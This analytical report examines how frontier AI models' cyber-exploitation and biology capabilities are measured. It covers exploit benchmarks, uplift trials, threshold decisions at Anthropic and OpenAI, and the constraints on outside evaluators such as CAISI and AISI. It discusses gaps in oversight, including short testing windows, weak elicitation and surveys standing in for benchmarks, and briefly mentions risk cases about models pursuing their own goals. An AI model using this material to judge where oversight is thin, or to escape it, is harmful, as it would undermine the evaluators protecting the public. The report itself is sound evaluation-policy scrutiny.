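| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |

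Mythos Preview led Opus 4.7 by 37 to 24 at triggering the flaw, and by 18 to 0 at the last stage. It looked like an ordinary improvement on CyberGym, probably because a model passes a CyberGym task by making the program crash in the right way. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with Firefox. Mythos Preview could cause the right crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, compared with 11 for Opus 4.8, but it had four times as many working exploits.

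The runs had the same turn limit, but their costs were very different. Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns because prices differ so much between companies, but an attacker limited by budget could buy four runs of GPT-5.5 for the price of one run of Mythos Preview. It is not clear that the extra runs would have helped much, since the weaker models often stalled with plenty of turns left.

(Anthropic's own count was 21 flaws rather than 18. It combined these runs with a second set in which the software prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when it worked inside OpenAI's own command-line program.)

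### ExploitGym: a larger test and a closer rival

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers many more software flaws in an easier setting. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary applications and code libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret, with the standard defences switched off. An AI judge decides whether the model used the intended flaw or found another way in. *ExploitGym* also repeats each successful task with the defences on.

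| Model | Used the intended flaw | Got the secret by any route | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's 157 successes with Opus 4.6's 15. This tenfold increase fairly represents the progress of Anthropic's own models but exaggerates progress among the best available models, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 54 successes, about a third of Mythos Preview's total. GPT-5.5 came closer still, and beat Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel by 22 to 12.

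Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but only moderately ahead on ExploitGym. Most of this difference between the benchmarks disappears on comparable tasks. ExploitBench leaves the defences on, which makes the tasks harder. On the V8 flaws in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview led by 38 to 27 with the defences off and by a wider margin, 17 to 3, with them on.

Both models' success rates look lower than they should because some of the 898 flaws probably cannot be exploited. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's researchers estimated that 60–70% can be. If 65% can be, Mythos Preview succeeded on 27% of the exploitable flaws, rather than 17% of all 898. Time also limited the results. When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview was still adding exploits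 well past the second hour.

### How much rests on Anthropic's word

Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on both public benchmarks. It gave its ExploitBench transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Anyone can read the transcripts of the publicly available models, but not those of Mythos Preview.

The arrangements for ExploitGym were looser. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the other companies' models, and people settled any disagreements. Only the Anthropic judge scored the runs that Anthropic carried out. When Wang and colleagues checked this judge against human experts, it wrongly accepted only 2 of 28 exploits that had used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. The effect of the prompts is harder to assess. Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and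 colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Neither group indicated how much difference the file made.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the exception, because it both built its tests and ran them. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published soon after Anthropic's announcement, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This is a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than 181 against 2. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies.

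Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. A few weeks later AISI received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version was better at the company attack. The industrial result matters more because it shows that the earlier failure was weak evidence of what the model could not do. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had given its partners the newer version on April 7, so AISI had first tested a weaker version than the one those companies were using.

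| Evidence | Who built the test | Who ran Mythos Preview | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox and Windows exploits | Anthropic | Anthropic | None reported |
| Crashes in OSS-Fuzz projects | Anthropic | Anthropic | None reported, and the test is private |
| Undiscovered flaws | Anthropic | Anthropic | Contractors reviewed 198 reports, and owners see the flaws in their own software |
| ExploitBench | Lee and Brumley | Anthropic | Lee and Brumley verified the transcripts |
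| ExploitGym | Wang and colleagues | Anthropic | A captured secret proves that the exploit ran |
| Simulated network attacks | AISI | AISI | AISI's own result |

It seems unlikely that Anthropic invented the jump, although it had a commercial interest in an impressive result and this table might make a sceptic uneasy. Anthropic's results on other people's tests point the same way as the results on its own, and AISI also found a lead, though a smaller one. The exact size of the jump is much less certain.

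### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Some security experts doubted that capabilities had jumped at all. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. According to the post, the main dispute is whether older models could have done largely the same things.

Benchmark results suggest that other models could not match Mythos Preview at exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and fitted a trend line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some people had found the two models equal, which Epoch AI attributes to early comparisons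 that used either a weaker version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The index is not fully independent of Anthropic. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four sources, and Anthropic itself ran the model on three of them: ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to develop and which tests whether models can steal money from smart contracts. The fourth is AISI's simulated attacks. AISI also tracks a separate trend using its shorter hacking tasks, measured by how long they take a person. In February it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than that trend, but AISI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview did, because it succeeded every time on all six of the longest tasks. AISI has not decided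 whether the two models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

The sceptics have a better case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised, though recognising a flaw may be much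 easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI seems right to conclude that the size of the improvement in finding flaws is unclear.

Mythos Preview might have been far ahead of the trend on exploits but close to it in general ability. Anthropic measured general ability with an index of many benchmarks, and compared the rate of improvement before and after a chosen date. The blog post *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that the later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. The range is wide partly because so few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos Preview did not break the trend once one allows for its larger size and the time that had passed, though he thought that being able to make models larger again was itself a break.

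Both sides could be right, because a steady improvement in general ability can produce a sudden improvement in writing exploits. Suppose an exploit takes 30 steps and every step has to work. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time will complete the exploit in less than 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in 74%. Those success rates are close to what Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview achieved on Firefox. The numbers are only illustrative, and real models can go back and repair a failed step. But the ExploitBench results fit this pattern, with the models level at the lowest stage and further apart at almost every stage above it. This explanation would also fit Carlini and colleagues' statement that Anthropic never trained the model specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working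 independently. If so, Anthropic could have forecast Mythos Preview's general ability quite accurately and still not have known it could write these exploits until staff asked it to.

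## How developers decide when their own tests are exhausted

When a model passes the tests that were supposed to rule out a dangerous ability, its developer still has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Most of these tests are easier than the real task, so Anthropic also uses harder "rule-in" tests, where a pass suggests that the model may have the ability. On two virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% rules the ability out, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more evidence is needed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one and 90% on the other.

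When a test is exhausted, developers have mostly relied on four substitutes. They add safeguards as if the model had the ability being tested, survey their own staff, run uplift trials, or ask experts for a judgement.

### Safeguards without proof

A developer can add safeguards without first establishing what the model can do. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth adding if

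p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the safeguards cost a hundredth of the harm they would prevent, the developer should add them whenever the probability of that harm without them is above 1%, so suggestive evidence is enough. The developer can make this decision without learning much about the model.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, without having determined whether the model needed them (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The protections included classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 had clearly beaten the previous model on some related tasks,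 and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic had also decided earlier to put the protections on its next top model even if it had not shown that they were necessary, partly to get practice with them. It reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the model "High" for biology, the level for models that can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could carry a model over it, even if each one looked minor. This reasoning is a good answer to a weakness in comparing each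 model only with the one before. A member of OpenAI's staff, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without safeguards against this risk. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating in August, again without definitive evidence.

OpenAI first rated a model "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026. It had studied past attacks that did severe harm and identified three skills that all of them required: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It set a test and a pass mark for each skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model has to pass all three tests to be "High", but passing them does not prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had "High" capability.

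GPT-5.3-Codex may have been rated High by a small margin. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough for a High rating. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the newer model succeeded on about three more attempts out of 102. The company's leaders also consider other evidence, so the rating may not have depended on this difference. Still, with a fixed pass mark, a difference that small can trigger new safeguards. Public statements can also leave out the uncertainty. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits" High, although OpenAI had only been unable to rule that out.

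In August 2026 OpenAI applied the rule at its highest level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra, based on a few days of internal testing and expert assessments. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that, after more tests, OpenAI had found that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 3 OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

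The suspicion about Astra became a finding in 25 days. In biology, OpenAI was still treating new models as High on a precautionary basis seven months after ChatGPT agent. This is probably because OpenAI can test hacking on its own computers in a few days, whereas a laboratory trial with novices takes months.

Precaution has weaknesses too. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, and the developer still has to rule out or prepare for the next threshold up. Precaution also makes safety depend on safeguards that outsiders may find hard to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical post from July 2025, complained that OpenAI's security standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim to have met it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, proposed that companies report test results both with and without safeguards. They compared two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o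 and o1. A test of ability alone would have rated the two about equal, since both answered 70–75% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions correctly. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%.

### What the biology questions measure

In most routine biology testing, models answer questions about laboratory work, and a group of experts answers the same questions for comparison. The results below come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex.

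| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | All the correct statements about a virology problem with images | 22.1% on average | Opus 4.6: 48.3% |
| Creative biology | Unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms | 14% (on some of the questions) | Opus 4.6: 60.3% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Facts that people normally learn only by doing the work | 63% for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for a consensus of experts | All models tested in July 2025 fell between the two |
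| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | How to repair a faulty laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert | All OpenAI models tested up to February 2026 scored lower |

These tests are exhausted to different degrees. Developers can no longer use VCT to show that a leading model knows less than a virologist, but models still score below the median expert on ProtocolQA. The comparison also depends on the expert score. OpenAI described its VCT set as 350 questions in both July 2025 and February 2026, but gave the human baseline as 40% the first time and 22.1% the second, perhaps because it had changed the scoring rule.

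For the higher ASL-4 threshold, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, Anthropic concluded that its automated biology tests were largely saturated. Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the rule-out mark on all six tasks in a computational biology set. Even an unsaturated test only measures whether the model gives the right answer, not whether a person in a laboratory could understand that answer, notice when it is wrong, and carry it out by hand.

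### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the trial that CSIS described in its primer, tested this step. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. They had chosen these models partly for their VCT scores.

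Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory trying to complete five tasks. Three of these formed the core of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

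| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, although the second comes close (P = 0.059). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Access to AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, without much effect on who finished.

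Anyone who treated VCT scores as a measure of practical danger would have expected AI to help more. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters in a separate survey predicted 12% and 27%. An exhausted test can therefore hide a danger, but it can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

The study suggests some reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, models often gave the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work, although using the models more did not predict success at growing cells.

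But the trial does not show that the models were harmless. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for a typical task also includes an uplift of 2.6 times, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and were not allowed to study outside the sessions. A determined attacker would not have these limits, but would have to obtain the materials and equipment that the trial supplied. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

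The trial was also old by the time it was published. The laboratory work ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the work ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. By publication, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. The trial is the best evidence here about what mid-2025 models did for novices, but it could not help Anthropic or OpenAI decide about the models they were releasing that month.

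### Smaller trials and expert judgement

Anthropic runs smaller uplift trials that can finish before a release. Participants write plans and do no laboratory work, so the trials take days rather than months, but again they do not test manual skill. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists spent up to 20 hours producing novel biological plans. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

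In another trial, PhD-level experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 8.4 for Opus 4. Opus 4.6 may have been slightly less useful than Opus 4.5, but the comparison is weak because the groups had three, four and two days respectively. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for concern. In earlier rounds, it treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. It now required an average below 1.8, arguing that real laboratory work leaves less room for error than a written plan. This change makes it easier for Anthropic to conclude that a model is safe. It didn't affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose average was above both thresholds, but it could for a later model.

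Expert red-teamers can judge whether a model's answer would be useful to an attacker. More than a dozen experts examined Opus 4.6 and found that it was good at summarising research and producing many ideas quickly, but presented good and bad ideas with similar confidence. Anthropic combined their opinions with the trial results and a risk model, and concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the ASL-4 threshold. The company acknowledged substantial uncertainty, partly because it cannot get restricted information about who might attempt such an attack and what they would need.

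Experts also have little time and may not see the model at its best. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, two of its virologists spent about ten hours on open-ended red-teaming. During some of SecureBio's other tests, the software changed and the agent began to answer after one short burst of reasoning instead of working through many steps. Its scores then fell below those of OpenAI's older model o3. Seven other experts, who had three to five hours each, thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and experienced researchers, but that its mistakes could set a moderately experienced person back by months. This fits the trial's finding that participants got further but did not finish more often.

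### Sixteen employees instead of a benchmark

By February 2026, Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were almost no longer useful for judging whether a model had reached the relevant threshold, AI R&D-4. A model reaches that threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests for this. In one, it had to speed up code used in AI development. It achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours.

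Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 would be more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more optimistic answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

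A company can run a staff survey in a few days, and the survey can reveal failures that no short task would, because the respondents use the model for the work in question. Several respondents thought the model had the raw ability but lacked judgement and lost track of large bodies of code.

The survey of 16 people could not support much confidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would therefore have ticked the same box as someone who thought it impossible. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more danger, and METR learned that one of them never directly answered the question. If any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in a way that made their answers imply less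 danger, the follow-up would have missed it.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. The second reason seems strong, but Anthropic could not have used it in February because the evidence came only after the release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought that Anthropic had reached the right decision through a system that had broken down, and that other companies' systems were worse.

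### Do the published results support the conclusions?

Stein-Perlman (2025) had made a broader version of METR's complaint the year before, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why those results meant that their models were safe. OpenAI found that o3 matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but still concluded that it was only "on the cusp" of the High threshold and did not specify what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that a biology test called LAB-Bench was too saturated to rule anything out for one model, then reported LAB-Bench results for the next model without mentioning the problem.

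He also thought the companies were underestimating their models through poor elicitation. On one test of AI research, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed several attempts at each task, the score rose to about 0.72.

The companies' best reply is that a model can beat experts on questions and still be of limited use to an attacker. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this, though it appeared after the decisions that Stein-Perlman criticised. Anthropic treats the pass marks on individual tests as reference points, and its executives consider all the evidence together. It also withholds details of the attacks that worry it most, to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. These are reasonable grounds for using judgement and keeping some of it private, but they do not explain why a company could not state beforehand what kind of result would change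 its conclusion. OpenAI came close to doing so for GPT-5.3-Codex, when it named the skills and tests that mattered and explained where the previous model had fallen short.

### From fixed thresholds to risk reports

Under the policy that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6, crossing a threshold triggered a defined set of protections. The AI R&D-4 threshold also required a written case that identified the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic (2025) had written such a case for Opus 4 as a trial run, though that model was below the threshold. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised a case for every frontier model more capable than that one, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult judgement about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

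Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made risk reports central. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the February risk report, approaching a threshold means that Anthropic has more to explain. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, and that the risk was therefore very low. If it became less confident about the first point, it would have to make its reports more comprehensive.

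A written argument lets a reviewer see which step is weak. METR found that Anthropic had not properly argued that AI research would give early warning of other dangers. It also found that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. But the evidence was no better in the new format, because the first step still relied mainly on the 16 employees. METR began the review on March 6 and gave Anthropic its final versions on April 27, almost three weeks after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

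OpenAI still uses named thresholds. After finding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, it strengthened its safeguards and released the model. The evidence in a system card can also change after the release decision. On September 22, 19 days after the release, OpenAI (2026) added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests to the card. These tests look for unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous skills.

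## Why outside evaluators often work with older measures

To test a new capability, an outside evaluator needs the model before its release, preferably with reduced safeguards. The evaluator also needs time, computing power and expert staff, and benefits from knowing what the developer's own testers have found. The developer controls most of these things. An evaluator that lacks them can still run an existing benchmark, because others have already written the tasks, checked the scoring and collected results for earlier models.

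### Four working days with GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's biology skills. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* had also reported in July 2026 that testers complained of having days instead of weeks.

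Four days is too short to build a hard new test. The two exploit benchmarks of May 2026 took about six weeks to appear after Anthropic's disclosure, with help from developers, and the laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks. In four days, a team can run question sets it already has and perhaps have a few experts question the model for a few hours.

Test results also depend on which version of the model the testers get. If a model could complete 80% of the tasks in a test, but its safeguards make it refuse three-quarters of the tasks regardless of difficulty, it will score 20%. The testers can count the refusals, but they can't tell which of the refused tasks the model would have completed. Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak* reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, said in May 2026 that developers often gave it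 versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers without such a version have to choose questions that the public model will answer, and those are probably further from the dangerous task.

Limited technical access can restrict which tests even governments can run. In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they could run only some cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The institutes normally estimate overall cyber ability from several benchmarks. For Kimi K3 they had only ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in one program, so the estimate was less certain than for other models.

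ExploitBench was still useful. Kimi K3 failed to use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the best US models succeeded with 20 on average. The benchmark was about two months old and much too hard for Kimi K3. Relying on an existing benchmark is a bigger problem when the best models have already passed it.

### What a new test costs

Axios reported that researchers often share a single connection to an unreleased model with other testers, and that the developer limits how fast they can use it. This rules out the kind of search that found ten complete takeovers in Anthropic's 7,000 attempts on open-source software. Even much smaller tests can be slow. The UK institute's simulated attack on a company network allows a model 100 million tokens, or units of text, per attempt. If a tester could use 100,000 tokens a minute, ten full-length attempts would take about a week, which is longer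 than the six calendar days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

Hacking tasks may themselves be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a test as large as ExploitBench would cost $2 million to $4 million, not counting the cost of running models on it.

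A developer can get software flaws more cheaply by having its own model find them. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on the runs in which Claude Mythos Preview found several dozen flaws in OpenBSD, although most of those were surely worth less than the ones Canal would need. One developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. But an outside evaluator would need an equally capable model to do this, and might have to run it against other people's computers.

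Expert staff are scarce. The evaluation field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have usually had some contact with the companies they assess. METR, for example, has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with other AI company staff.

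### Access depends on good relations

When NPR reported on the field in September 2026, no law required developers to let outsiders test their models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thought this explained both the short testing periods and the limited connections. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

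AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard leaves large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers, and the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who writes a favourable report in the hope of being hired and invited back. The incentive is real, but that doesn't show that any actual evaluator has softened a finding.

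*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes access agreements as individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Some of the paper's several dozen contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, but developers have not published contracts that would contradict their account. An established benchmark may be the easiest thing to agree on, since the developer has probably already run it and knows roughly what the result will be.

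Secrecy also makes it hard to know which new test to build. In March 2026, an outsider who read Anthropic's published work would have learned that its best model was much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Only Anthropic and its partners had reason to think a new exploit test was urgent.

The need to keep assessments current can itself favour older tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it, and users change what they do with it. They want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Under that rule, the UK institute's first result on Mythos Preview, that it could not complete a simulated industrial attack, would have lapsed as soon as Anthropic supplied a newer version, which did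 complete it. If findings expire this quickly, evaluators have to repeat their work often, and a fixed benchmark takes much less work to repeat than a fresh investigation by experts.

### The US and UK institutes

A government institute can afford staff and tests that a small non-profit cannot, and it may have more influence with developers. The American and British institutes differ greatly in how far they have been able to use these advantages.

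| | CAISI, later CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Findings listed in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Claude Mythos and Fable | None | Several vulnerabilities |
| Direct power over developers | None | None |

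The British budget in this table comes from two ratios that seem to conflict, mainly because the sources count US funding differently. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts British funding at about eight times the US figure, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million that the US centre receives each year. Transformer added half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, for a total of $15 million. The British budget is therefore about $80 million by the first ratio and just under $90 million by the second.

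The system cards suggest that the UK institute finds more than CAISI, but developers decide what goes into the cards, and CAISI may report some findings privately. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Cumhuriyet. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its influence was weak, though. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the US government imposed export controls on them, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

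CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

### Why CAISI stopped publishing its reports

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI also claimed that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* challenged that claim because an independent index showed the gap holding roughly steady. Readers could compare the two results because CAISI had published its own.

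On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that, among other things, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The next week the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those officials, who acted amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally.

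Security concerns are a plausible reason to withhold details of what a model can hack, but they do less to explain why CAISI reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. It is hard to see how those findings would help an attacker. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary about these reports, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to research this subject and publish evaluations as appropriate. A struggle over who controls testing may have contributed. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House did not give a specific public reason.

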